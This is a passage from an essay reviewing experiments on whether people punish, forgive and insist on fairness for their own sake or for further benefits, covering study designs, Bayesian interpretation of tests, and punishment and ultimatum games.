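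Isolation is harder to apply to moral values, partly because fair shares cannot exist without people to share. Moore's own principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, adds another difficulty. Suppose a woman thinks a murder is bad, at −10, and the murderer's suffering is also bad, at −5, but that the fit between his guilt and his suffering is worth +8. For her, the murder with punishment totals −7, and the murder without it −10. Someone who asked her about the suffering alone would hear −5 and might conclude that she doesn't value retribution for its own sake. To find out whether she does, they would have to ask her to compare a guilty man who suffers for his crime with the same man going free.

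### Why people's reasons are weak evidence

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson argue in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002) against relying on people's own explanations of why they want wrongdoers punished, partly because people tend to agree with every justification they are offered. All the justifications sound respectable, and nothing forces a choice. In one of their studies, 351 Princeton students rated their support for two philosophies of punishment from 1 to 7. The average was 5.4 for desert and 4.7 for deterrence. The correlation between the two ratings was only −0.09, so students who strongly supported one were hardly any less likely to support the other. Many of them may have cared about both, but such ratings cannot show which of the two determines the sentences they would give.

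The other reason is that people may not know their own motives. They sometimes decide first and then find a plausible reason. Carlsmith and colleagues cite a study by the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross, in which people who had defended the death penalty as a deterrent still supported it after seeing evidence that it did not deter. Conversely, a person who says "fair is fair" may have learned the rule because it is useful but be unable to explain what it is for.

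Carlsmith and colleagues therefore inferred people's motives from the sentences they chose. They wrote short accounts of a crime and varied the facts that should matter on only one of the two theories. As with the thieves who usually get away, a crime that is hard to detect calls for a heavier sentence only on the deterrence theory. Desert depends on how serious the wrong was and whether there was any excuse. So some students read about embezzlement and others about the illegal dumping of toxic waste, and in each case the crime was either easy or hard to detect. The researchers then looked at which facts changed the sentences. (Seriousness did, and ease of detection did not.)

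Researchers have to show that ordinary people see the connection between each fact and its theory. In a preliminary study, 117 students read short descriptions of the two theories and sorted pieces of information by the theory they belonged to. On average they sorted 72 per cent correctly, and 68 per cent of the students connected the detection rate with deterrence. Researchers also have to show that people notice the facts. In a later study, students rated difficulty of detection at 5.6 out of 7 for the crimes that were hard to detect and 2.8 for the easy ones. So they had noticed the difference, even though it did not affect the sentences they gave.

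Facts that matter on only one theory are harder to find. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014) raises the possibility that a consequentialist could also want punishments to be proportionate. Bentham did, so both theories predict heavier sentences for worse crimes. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that in some versions the crime stayed the same and only the motive changed. The embezzler either sent the money to underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on himself. But this changes the consequences too, because the money probably does more good in the workers' hands. A better test would compare two embezzlers with these motives who both lose the money before they can use it.

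The test can also mislead when it uses facts that matter to deterrence. When the researchers asked students to sentence as a believer in deterrence would, the students mostly raised the sentence whether or not the crime was hard to detect. Perhaps some people want to deter crime but misjudge what deterrence requires. They might then ignore how hard a crime is to detect even though they value punishment as a means of deterrence.

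### Showing people one version or both

In these studies each student read only one version of the crime, which psychologists call a between-subjects design. Baron argues for a within-subject design, in which each person sees both versions. People who see only one version may give answers that they would call a mistake if they compared the two. Someone who reads only about a punishment that does no good may punish as usual because she assumes it has the usual benefits. If she sees both versions side by side and still gives the same answer, she does so knowing that one of the punishments lacks those benefits.

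Baron and his colleague Ilana Ritov used adjacent cases in this way. In one case, a heavier penalty would make a drug company try harder to make a safe product. In the other, it would make the company stop selling the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. The heavier penalty would do harm in the second case, not just fail to help, yet most people set the same penalty in both.

A within-subject design also shows what each person does in both conditions. Suppose 90 per cent of one group insist on a fair division when it brings a benefit, and 60 per cent of another group insist on one when it doesn't. The benefit evidently matters to some people, but comparing separate groups doesn't identify them.

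The disadvantage is that people who see both versions can guess what the researcher is testing. Some will change their answer because they think the difference must be there for a reason, and others will repeat it to look principled. A researcher can reduce the problem by giving each person one version at random, recording the answer, and only then showing the other version. The first answers allow a between-subjects comparison, and each person's pair of answers allows a within-subject one.

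Baron sees a different limit, which is that people who have seen both versions will usually endorse some rule that fits their answers, so nobody can accuse them of breaking their own rules. To call the answers wrong, a critic needs an independent standard, and Baron's is consequentialism. This limit matters less to someone who only wants to know what people value, but it suggests also asking people whether the two situations seem equivalent to them. The psychologist Deborah Frisch asked this in a study that Baron cites, and people often said no, even when researchers had assumed the situations were equivalent.

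### When the benefit has not really gone

A removal test can fail because the person doesn't believe the scenario. In one case, Baron and Ritov told people that the penalty was secret, that the company was insured and about to go out of business, and that the penalty would not affect anyone's future behaviour. Many people would still have wanted to punish the company, but some of them might have thought that the secret would leak, or that the owners would start another company. Researchers can check for this by asking afterwards whether the penalty would change what anyone does. If a respondent says yes, her wish to punish is no evidence that she values punishment for its own sake.

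Even someone who accepts the story may imagine remote effects, such as a bad precedent. Baron admits this is possible but says people rarely give reasons of this kind. However, stated reasons can tell us little. His stronger reply is that a researcher can describe the outcomes without the decisions that led to them and ask which is better. If a woman agrees that breaking a promise leads to the better outcome but still refuses to break it, remote effects are unlikely to be her reason. This check works for constraints but less well for ultimate goals. A woman whose goal is fairness may count an unfair division as part of what makes an outcome worse, so her ranking will agree with her choice.

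People also answer from habit, especially when they are in a hurry. It helps to give them time to think and show them both versions, but neither will undo habits learned over a lifetime. Baron suspects that many such answers come from useful rules that people apply too widely.

Finally, the person may hold the value as a means to another end. The father who still gives equal amounts to daughters who will never be reconciled may want to think of himself as a good parent. The test should then remove that end too, though it is hard to be sure that no others remain.

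Nearly all of these failures make a purposive value look ultimate, because the person keeps to it for a benefit that the researcher thinks is gone. The opposite error also occurs, though it seems less common. For example, someone who values fairness for its own sake may abandon it in an artificial case because she doesn't want to seem unreasonable.

### How much a result should change our minds

A hypothetical example shows how much these failures matter. Suppose a researcher assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to a woman holding fairness as an ultimate value and 0.5 to her holding it only as a means. In a removal test, someone who holds fairness as an ultimate value keeps to it with probability 0.9. Someone who holds it only as a means should give it up, but keeps to it with probability 0.3 because of disbelief, habit and the other failures. Suppose the woman keeps to fairness in this test.

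Out of 200 people like her, 100 hold fairness as ultimate, and 90 of them keep to it. The other 100 hold it as a means, and 30 of them keep to it. So 90 of the 120 people who keep to it hold it as ultimate, and the posterior probability, which is the probability after seeing the result, is 0.75. In symbols:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the researcher checks whether people believe that the benefit has gone, this might cut the 0.3 to 0.1. Then only 10 people who hold fairness as a means would keep to it, and the posterior would rise to 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Making the test perfectly sensitive to ultimate values would raise the posterior much less. If all 100 people who hold fairness as ultimate kept to it, but 30 of the others still did, the posterior would be only about 0.77.

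The starting probability also matters. A researcher who began at 0.2 would reach about 0.43 without the check and 0.69 with it. Repeating the test helps only if the second version would fail for different reasons than the first. Two independent results without the check would raise a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.9. But if the woman keeps to fairness both times because she never believes that the benefit has gone, the second result adds nothing.

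In a real study, researchers would have to estimate the 0.3. One way is to run a removal test on something people clearly do only as a means, such as looking both ways before crossing a road. Participants could be told that the police have closed the road to traffic. If three in ten say they would look anyway, habit or disbelief produces that answer about 30 per cent of the time. The figure could well be higher for fairness, since parents and teachers spend years teaching it.

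## Whether people punish and show mercy for a further benefit

Most experiments on why people punish take one of two forms. In one, people read about a crime and choose a sentence, while the researcher varies how blameworthy the criminal is and how much crime a sentence could prevent. In the other, people play a game for money and can pay to reduce the earnings of a player who behaved badly. The crime stories can cover murder and fraud, but readers pay nothing to punish. Players in the games give up real money to punish, though only a few francs or dollars, and the offence is usually just stinginess.

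### Which facts change the sentence

Carlsmith and colleagues ran three studies of the first kind with Princeton students. In the first study, 336 students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. The amount of blame depended on the crime or the embezzler's motive, and the need for deterrence on how hard such crimes are to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. These are the average ratings with all versions combined:

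| | Less blameworthy criminal | More blameworthy criminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less need for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More need for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The more blameworthy criminals got about 1.3 points more, which was the difference between several months and slightly more than a year in jail. A greater need for deterrence added only about 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

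The publicity part of this result is weaker evidence than the detection part. The researchers assumed that someone who wants to deter crime will punish more heavily when the press covers the case, to make an example of the offender. But a well-publicized sentence also reaches more would-be offenders, so a shorter one might deter just as well, and a believer in deterrence could reasonably keep the sentence the same.

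The second study, with 329 students, used sharper contrasts. The less blameworthy criminal embezzled money to help underpaid workers, and the more blameworthy one dumped toxic waste for profit. The crime was either easy to detect and little reported, or very hard to detect and widely reported. The average sentence rose from 2.9 on the scale (three or four weeks in jail) for the embezzler to 5.0 (a year) for the dumper. Detection and publicity again had no measurable effect. Afterwards, 96 of the students sentenced the same criminal twice more, once as a believer in desert would and once as a believer in deterrence would. Their own sentences had averaged 3.8, close to the 3.7 they gave for desert and well below the 4.8 for deterrence.

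In the third study, 351 students read that a company had discovered embezzlement but did not yet know who was responsible. They said how much it should spend on catching the culprit and on preventing similar crimes, on a scale where 4 was the normal amount. On average they chose 5.5 for prevention and 4.2 for catching the culprit. Then they learned that the culprit had been found, and chose a sentence, which depended on the motive for the crime and not on how hard the crime was to detect. Even for prevention, they wanted the company to spend more if this embezzler had gambled the money away, but not if embezzlement was hard to detect.

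The paper's abstract says that these students had "strongly stated preferences for deterrence", which overstates the conflict between their words and their sentences. When asked directly, the same students rated desert slightly above deterrence. People can also want a company to have better controls and want embezzlers to get what they deserve without contradiction. The study does show that people who support deterrence in general hardly use it when they sentence a particular person.

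The averages may also hide a minority who do use deterrence. In the first study, 35 per cent of the students leaned towards desert when asked about principles, and 26 per cent leaned towards deterrence. Those who leaned towards deterrence took slightly more notice of detection and publicity, though the difference might be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Carlsmith and colleagues tested whether students would use the facts about deterrence if these were more obvious. Another 138 students sentenced the toxic-waste dumper and then learned how his type of crime had changed over ten years. Its harm and its frequency had each either stayed the same or increased. Greater harm led 21 per cent more of the students to raise the sentence, while greater frequency led only 5 per cent more to do so, which again could be chance.

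### Offenders who may strike again

Prison can also prevent crime by keeping dangerous people locked up, which criminologists call incapacitation. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, gave 54 students ten criminal cases that differed in how serious the offence was and how likely the offender was to commit another. The students gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the likelihood of another offence made no difference.

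This is more surprising than the results on deterrence. It takes some thought to work out how detection rates should affect a sentence, but it is obvious that locking up a dangerous man keeps him from attacking people outside. So the students probably understood why the danger mattered, even though they ignored it.

A second experiment, with 83 undergraduates, produced one exception. When a brain tumour had caused the offender's violence, the students wanted to confine him to prevent further harm rather than punish him as he deserved. This shows that people can consider prevention when they decide what to do with an offender, but if they blame him, they seem to consider what he deserves instead. People who cared only about safety would treat the man with the tumour like any other man who was equally likely to attack someone.

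### Penalties that prevent nothing

A person who ignores small differences in how much good a punishment does might still care whether it does any good. In *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law*, Baron and Ritov (1993) asked students, retired judges, economists and others about cases such as the drug company and the secret penalty, and the penalties they chose generally did not depend on the effect on future behaviour. Baron reports similar results from a study of hazardous waste whose participants included judges and legislators, so the pattern isn't limited to students who have never thought about sentencing.

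It is less clear that these people wanted retribution. The cases about vaccines and birth-control pills involved no clear negligence, and on most accounts of desert a company that took reasonable care deserves no punishment when someone is hurt anyway. People also set higher penalties when the company paid the victim directly than when it paid the government. This suggests that they wanted the company to put right the harm it had caused, which is a different aim from making it suffer for a wrong. (Or they were applying a rule that whoever causes harm must pay, in cases where the rule does no good.)

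Studies of the death penalty raise a similar problem. According to Carlsmith and colleagues, several surveys, including one by Ellsworth and Ross, found that deterrence was the reason people most often gave for supporting it. Supporters in that survey who were unmoved by evidence against deterrence may still have had another practical reason, since an executed murderer cannot kill again. Carlsmith and colleagues also cite Tyler and Weber, who found that neither fear of crime nor having been a victim of it strongly predicted how harshly people wanted to punish. That makes practical reasons less likely as a general explanation of why people want to punish.

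### When people do take account of prevention

Carlsmith and colleagues suggested that people might think about deterrence when they consider a type of crime, and about desert when they sentence a particular person. People asked about insider trading as a social problem may find it obvious that a crime so hard to detect needs heavy penalties. But when sentencing one insider trader, they may feel it is unfair to punish him more because others are not caught.

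Under the standard economic theory of deterrence, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. Suppose a theft does $200 of harm. If the police catch half of all thieves, a fine of $400 makes thieves pay $200 per theft on average. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be $2,000.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade tested the rule in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*. They gave people personal injury cases that were identical except for the probability of detection, and asked how much the defendant should pay in punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation. The probability did not affect the answers. They then asked about general policies under which judges or officials would raise penalties when detection was unlikely and lower them when it was likely. Substantial majorities rejected these policies. This second result counts against the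 suggestion that people reason about deterrence when they think about policy. It also makes it harder to argue that people overlooked the probabilities, since the policy questions were specifically about them.

Five more recent experiments at the University of Waterloo, reported in *When does the chance of getting caught matter?*, had a different result. People recommended harsher punishments for property crimes when the offender was less likely to get caught, whether the victim was an identifiable individual, society at large or the participant. But they raised the punishments by less than the economic rule requires, and they did not raise them at all for crimes that caused bodily harm.

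Embezzlement is a property crime too, so the type of crime doesn't explain why the Princeton students ignored the chance of detection. Perhaps the later experiments made the chances easier to compare. People seem to adjust punishments for theft somewhat for deterrence, but to base punishments for violence mostly on the harm done. The claim that they never adjust punishments for deterrence is therefore too strong.

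The best evidence that people treat punishment partly as a means comes from testing whether their views on punishment change when they learn of another way to prevent crime. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) ran seven studies to challenge the view, defended most prominently by Paul Robinson, that the law should follow the public's ideas of desert. In the last two studies, they told people about plausible treatment programmes for offenders. This information changed how much punishment people thought the offenders deserved and made them more inclined to favour indeterminate sentences, whose length depends on the offender's progress, over fixed ones. The researchers concluded that people will depart from desert if they believe something else can prevent further crimes, except when the crime is among the most serious.

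If people wanted offenders to suffer only for its own sake, a treatment programme should not have changed their minds. But people in these studies may have chosen less punishment because they thought the offender deserved less. Programmes treat problems such as addiction and mental illness, and a man who robs a shop because he is addicted may seem less to blame than one who does it for fun. This explanation would fit the finding that treatment changed people's judgements of what the offender deserved. A cleaner test would offer a form of prevention that is unrelated to the offender's character, such as an electronic tag that makes another robbery impossible.

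Even on the first explanation, people placed some value on desert. They gave up some of it with lesser crimes and much less with the worst ones. Someone who values both desert and safety, and thinks desert matters more as the crime gets worse, would behave this way.

### Paying to punish in secret

The participants in these studies sentenced imaginary offenders at no cost to themselves. Earlier work, including a 2006 study by Carlsmith, had shown that facts about what an offender deserves affect such sentences more than facts about deterrence. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) asked how much people would pay for retribution that could not deter anyone.

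They used a game with three players. A punisher and a bystander each receive 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to a third player, the trustee. The researchers multiply whatever the trustee receives by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee then sends back half, a quarter or none of one player's money, while a computer decides how much the other player gets back. Finally, the punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice the amount spent. For example, if the trustee keeps all of the punisher's money, the punisher can pay 2 francs to take 4 from the trustee.

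In half of the games the trustee would learn whether the punisher had punished him, and in the other half he would never find out. He couldn't work it out from his earnings either, because he didn't know how much he had received in total or how much the computer had sent back. The punishers had to pass a quiz on the instructions before they started, which removes much of the worry that people in a removal test don't believe the benefit has gone.

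The punishers were 111 men in Zurich with an average age of 23. Each played 54 games, always with different partners, and the researchers paid them for one game chosen at random. The punishers were taking money from real people, whose decisions the researchers had collected beforehand.

The men punished stingy trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was secret. The table gives the size of this difference as Cohen's d, a standard measure where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

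| Who the trustee was dealing with | Secret: whether to punish | Secret: amount spent | Open: whether to punish | Open: amount spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The punisher himself | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| The bystander | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The weakest result is the amount that men spent on secret punishment for the bystander's sake (p = 0.052), so the evidence is better for retribution by victims than by onlookers.

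Crockett and colleagues also tested whether the men punished only because they disliked seeing someone else end up with more money. In some games the computer made both of the trustee's decisions, so the trustee ended up just as rich but had done nothing wrong. When the punishment was secret, the men punished trustees who had chosen to keep everything more than trustees for whom the computer had chosen it. So envy or a wish for equal earnings can explain at most part of what they did.

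This control matters because other experiments suggest that a wish for equality explains a lot of the punishment in games. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people, from representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, play six games that separated different reasons for punishing. The most common strategy was never to punish, and those who did punish often seemed to have egalitarian motives. If most people will not pay to punish anyone, the Zurich results cannot show that everyone has a strong wish for retribution. People who will not pay may still have some wish for it, since they can think that a cheat deserves to lose money without wanting to pay for it themselves.

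The men's own accounts of their motives were a poor guide. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75. Those who rated deterrence highly did spend more on open punishment than on secret punishment (r = 0.42). But ratings of retribution had no relation to spending on secret punishment of deliberate stinginess (r = 0.02). Either the men did not know that they wanted retribution or they did not like to admit it. (The significance levels reported for these correlations fit a sample of about 45 better than one of 111, so the questionnaire results may come from only some of the men.)

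Children also seem to punish both for retribution and for a further benefit. Marshall, Yudkin and Crockett (2021), in *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives*, found that young children punished a wrongdoer even when this could only be retribution. According to Neuroscience News' *Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’*, the children punished considerably more when punishment could also teach the wrongdoer a lesson. The result makes it less likely that adults learn to want retribution only after years of following rules about deterrence. Children could still have learned to want it, though, because even young children have often seen adults punish people.

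The balance between deterrence and retribution can also depend on whether people decide alone or in a group. *Third-Party Punishment* (2014) describes an experiment in which onlookers could punish players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Groups punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive, and the paper contrasts them with individuals who decided alone. If this holds up, a jury might care more about deterrence than its members would separately. People who have to justify a penalty to others may look for a purpose that everyone can accept.

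One further benefit of punishing strangers is self-protection, since someone who mistreats others may mistreat you next. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that when people don't know how a player will treat them, they infer it from how he treats others, and these inferences predict how much they punish him. When they do know, his treatment of them drives their punishment instead. The researchers conclude that the human tendency to punish evolved to defend personal interests, which is a claim about the tendency's origin rather than what people want now. If people only ever punished to protect themselves, the men in Zurich should not have paid for secret punishment. A trustee who doesn't know he has been punished has no reason to treat them better, and each man met a new trustee in every game.

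### Whether punishment is a message

The main objection to reading these results as evidence for retribution is that people may punish to communicate. They may use a prison sentence or a fine as a forceful way to tell the offender, the victim and everyone else that what the offender did was wrong.

The message could itself be a means to a further benefit, such as teaching the offender to behave or reminding others of the rules. Baron counts such effects as deterrence in a broad sense. But people may also want the offender to understand his guilt as an end in itself. In Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the hero takes care to let his enemies know who has ruined them and why, though he isn't trying to improve their conduct. For someone like him, the offender's understanding is an ultimate value, and making the offender suffer would not be enough without it.

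The studies with stories cannot settle whether people punish to send a message, because any punishment in them would show the offender that people condemn what he did. The Princeton results on publicity are slightly relevant. If people chose sentences to send the public a message, they might have chosen longer ones when the public would hear about them, but they did not. These results don't show whether people want to send the offender a message.

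Secret punishment is a better test because the trustee never receives the message. The men in Zurich still punished him, so a wish to communicate with him cannot be the whole explanation. That wish may still have played a part, since they punished more when he would find out. Crockett and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which a chance to express disapproval could replace taking money away. This substitution suggests that some people fine others partly to express disapproval, and will use words instead if they can.

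However, the difference between open and secret punishment may partly reflect a desire for retribution, so it does not show how much people care about deterrence. As Crockett and colleagues point out, it hurts to learn that someone has punished you, so a person who wants the trustee to suffer can cause more suffering for the same money by punishing openly. That person could prefer open punishment without wanting to deter anyone or valuing communication for its own sake. If so, the secret games underestimate how much people want retribution.

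Even when punishment was secret, the researchers could also see what each man did, and he may have wanted to show them, or himself, that he does not tolerate cheating. *Does suffering suffice?* raises the related possibility that people punish out of habitual concern for their reputation even when nobody relevant can see them. It also argues that the experiments show too little to support a strong retributive view. Many people punish in secret but most do not, and people punish more when it is not secret, so the offender's suffering does not seem to be enough for most of them. This is a fair objection to the claim that people care only about desert, but desert could still be one of several things they value for their own sake.

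Very long sentences, by contrast, can send a message without adding suffering. A man serving life in prison cannot serve a second life sentence after the first, so the second makes him suffer no more. Yet *Punishment after Life* reports that people supported such consecutive sentences. They still did so when the experiments included parole as an option, to test or rule out practical reasons such as using the second sentence to prevent parole. People may want the court to recognize the second victim or to state how bad the crimes were. If so, they care about the judgement itself. They might also just add up the sentences for each crime without thinking about how long people live.

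Other people seem to want more than to express disapproval. *Retributive Philanthropy* studied people who give money to punish a wrongdoer, and reports that these donors care whether the punishment is real or merely symbolic. A donor who only wanted to express disapproval should be content with symbolic punishment, so the result counts against the objection that people punish only to communicate. It doesn't establish that donors want retribution for its own sake, because they might also want real punishment as a deterrent.

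### How far the results apply elsewhere

The participants in the central experiments were mostly students at Princeton and young men in Zurich. Carlsmith and colleagues argued that highly educated students are, if anything, more likely than other people to reason about deterrence. This is a guess, though it may be right, and it doesn't address whether the results hold in societies with different courts and customs. Claessens and colleagues used large British and American samples, which are an improvement on students, but both countries are rich and English-speaking.

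*Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, a wider survey, reports that people who believe more strongly in free will also tend to be more punitive. The paper links this to desert, because someone who could have acted otherwise is responsible for what he did. The students' response to the man with the brain tumour fits this explanation well. But belief in deterrence could also explain the correlation. Threatening people with prison works only if they can choose to avoid it, so someone who thinks criminals choose freely has a reason to expect punishment to deter them. Researchers would need to run something like the secret punishment game in many countries to find out whether people there want retribution for its own sake.

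### Mercy and forgiveness

Few experiments test mercy in the same way, and none of the researchers above set out to run one. Some of their results are about leniency, but leniency has several causes. The Princeton students gave the embezzler who helped underpaid workers a lighter sentence because they blamed him less, which is a matter of justice, not mercy. The people who heard about treatment programmes also became more lenient, either because treatment would prevent further crimes, which makes leniency a means to safety, or because the offender seemed less guilty, which is again a matter of what he deserved.

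A player who refuses to punish in a game isn't necessarily showing mercy. In the study by Claessens and colleagues, the most common strategy was never to punish, but this also saved players money, and some may not have cared about the offence.

Forgiveness after an apology is hard to interpret for another reason. A remorseful offender seems less wicked, so he may deserve less punishment. His remorse may also suggest that he did the harm by accident or is less likely to do it again. Carlsmith and colleagues left remorse out of their stories because it matters on several theories of punishment. For the same reason, if people forgive the remorseful, we can't tell whether they value forgiveness for its own sake or because it rewards people who are likely to behave better.

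A better experiment would reverse the secret punishment game. Suppose a trustee has kept all of a bystander's money and been fined 4 francs for it under the game's rules. Another player can pay 1 franc to cancel the fine, and the trustee will never learn about the fine or its cancellation. He therefore cannot respond with gratitude or reform, and the player gains no reputation for kindness. If she pays anyway, she is not showing mercy for the sake of those benefits.

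She might still want to help anyone who has lost 4 francs, or to make everyone's earnings more equal. So the experiment would also need games in which a trustee who had treated everyone fairly lost the same amount by bad luck and ended up with the same earnings. A player who cares only about losses or about equality should pay as often for the unlucky trustee as for the guilty one. One who also cares about desert should pay more often for the unlucky trustee. If some players paid more often for the guilty one, they would apparently value letting people off for its own sake. But a compassionate player might help both equally, because she responds to the loss and ignores what either of them deserves. A player who cares about everyone's welfare would behave the same way. To tell the two apart, the researchers could let the player give the franc's worth of relief to a third person instead, and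 see whether she still helped the offender.

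## Whether people hold to fairness and rights when no one gains by it

Throwing away something useful to keep two people's shares equal makes nobody richer, so anyone who does it must want equal shares for some reason other than the goods themselves. In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, Shaw and Olson (2012) told children that two people had the same amount and one item remained, which the child could either give out or have thrown away. Children aged 6 to 8 had it thrown away, even when they could have kept it themselves.

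Children in China, Israel and the United States are less willing to throw away the spare item when it is worth more than an eraser, but about half of them still chose to throw away a smartphone or money (presumably imaginary) to avoid an unequal division.

### Equal shares and equal chances

The children may have wanted equal shares, or they may only have wanted to avoid favouring anyone. In *Fairness as partiality aversion* (2014), Shaw and Olson later let children aged 5 to 8 either spin a wheel to decide who got the item or throw it away. The children preferred to spin if the wheel gave both recipients the same chance, but to throw the item away if the only wheel on offer favoured one recipient. Either wheel leaves one recipient with more than the other, so a child who wanted equal shares above all would have refused to spin even the fair one. A child who only wanted the item to benefit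 someone would have spun the biased wheel.

The psychologists Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) explain such results by proposing that children object to an unequal division when it implies that someone is less worthy of respect, which a fair draw does not imply. They think this concern begins at about age 3, among children who have worked together on something.

Adults care about equal chances too. *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (Baron, 1993) describes a study by Keller and Sarin in which people compared ways for a risk to fall on two people. In one option, the first person dies and the second lives. In another, each has a 50 per cent chance of dying. Exactly one person dies in both options, yet people preferred the one with equal chances. They liked a third option even better, with a 50 per cent chance that both die and a 50 per cent chance that both live, so they also wanted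 the two people to share the same fate.

Baron points out that equal chances leave both people with some hope, and that a survivor may grieve for the person who died. Someone who cares only about welfare could therefore have the same preferences. To remove such feelings, he imagines giving lottery tickets to his two nephews, who will never know where the tickets came from. He can give one ticket to each, or ten to one of them. Ten tickets make it more likely that a nephew wins, but he suspects that many people would still think it wrong to favour one boy.

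The wheel experiments are consistent with either a constraint against playing favourites oneself or an ultimate goal of minimising the number of biased decisions anyone makes. To tell these apart, a researcher could test whether a child would spin one biased wheel to stop another child from spinning two.

Some of the children may have had a more practical motive, such as hoping that an adult who saw them throw chocolate away would think well of them. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues tested for this motive in *Children develop a veil of fairness*. According to Yale Daily News' *Fairness develops early, Yale study finds* (2012), an adult gave a child of about 7 two chocolate bars, set two aside for someone else, and asked what to do with a fifth. In the other version, the adult left the room. The children behaved fairly more often when people were looking.

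For some children, then, fairness is at least partly a means to a good reputation. ProSocial World (2014) notes that this doesn't explain why people think well of those who are fair. People may admire fairness for its own sake, or just prefer partners who won't cheat them.

Envy may explain why a child rejects a smaller share than another child's, but it can't explain why she rejects a larger one. Refusing a larger share is therefore better evidence of a concern for fairness, though Blake (2015) suggests that it may also signal that the child would be a good partner who does not exploit others. ProSocial World (2015) describes a study of 866 children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The dislike of getting less than another child appeared earlier and in more countries than the dislike of getting more.

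### Refusing an unfair offer when only the refuser loses

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers, but they could have several reasons, since refusing both punishes a stingy proposer and makes the two players' earnings equal.

The impunity game removes both of these effects, because the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. In the private version, he never learns that she refused. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared the games in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). They found that 60 to 70 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 30 to 40 per cent did so in the impunity game, with a similar rate in the private version.

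This is strong evidence that some people refuse for reasons other than punishment, but it is poor evidence that they want equal shares. If the proposer offers 20 francs out of 100 and the responder accepts, he has 80 and she has 20. If she refuses, he still has 80 and she has nothing, which is more unequal. Someone whose ultimate goal was equality would take the 20 francs. A person who refuses may instead be observing a constraint against taking part in unfair deals, or she may just be angry.

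Yamagishi and colleagues favour anger as the explanation. They argue that anger and moral disgust make people disregard the immediate consequences, which helps them preserve their integrity and a reputation for standing firm. Their argument is mainly about why people have such emotions. A responder who refuses in private gains no reputation from it and may not be thinking about reputation at all. In a later paper, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues also denied that refusals in the ordinary ultimatum game are evidence of "strong reciprocity", the willingness to reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour at one's own expense.

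Other researchers have found far fewer refusals. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, had each participant play 24 ultimatum games and 24 impunity games. Proposers could offer half or 20 per cent without knowing which game they were playing, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. Yet they said that unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game, which counts against the idea that anger alone makes people refuse.

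Buskens and colleagues think the earlier experiments were less natural, because in some of them responders saw only unfair offers, or a preset number of them, and may have doubted that a real person had made the offers. Their own design has a weakness too, since a person might refuse one insulting offer on principle but get tired of giving up money by the tenth. Another experiment, *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, found some refusals in private and significantly more in public. So a minority of people probably refuse even when it achieves nothing, but the size of that minority depends heavily on the set-up.

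In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) asked about a thousand Americans to state the smallest offer they would accept out of 10 pence. They asked half the participants to decide according to what they thought was morally right. In the impunity game, refusals would be private.

| | Ultimatum game | Impunity game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest acceptable offer, no instruction | 4.0 pence | 3.4 pence |
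| Smallest acceptable offer, told to do what is right | 4.0 pence | 4.2 pence |
| Demanded half, no instruction | 47% | 37% |
| Demanded half, told to do what is right | 50% | 56% |

When people thought about what was right, most demanded half in a game where the demand could hurt only themselves. This is consistent with treating fairness as a constraint, or at least believing that one should. But the demand cost them very little. The whole sum was 10 pence, and they named their minimum before seeing an offer. Most proposers offered half, and a person who demanded half lost nothing when offered it.

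There is also some doubt that their demands had much to do with fairness. In a larger experiment reported in the same paper, participants filled in a questionnaire about their moral views. In the impunity game, people who put more weight on care and fairness set lower minimums. People who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity set higher ones. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest that the first group may have realized that refusing would achieve nothing. If so, private refusal may owe more to pride or loyalty to a code than to a wish for fair outcomes. (The analysis was exploratory, so this needs repeating.)

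People can also be fair without refusing unfair treatment. Henrich and Henrich ran the ultimatum game in two villages in Fiji and at Emory University in the United States. Most villagers accepted offers of zero, while all the students refused them. Yet the villagers made fairly equal offers, and unless they misjudged their neighbours, they were not doing it to avoid a refusal.

### Which inequalities people accept

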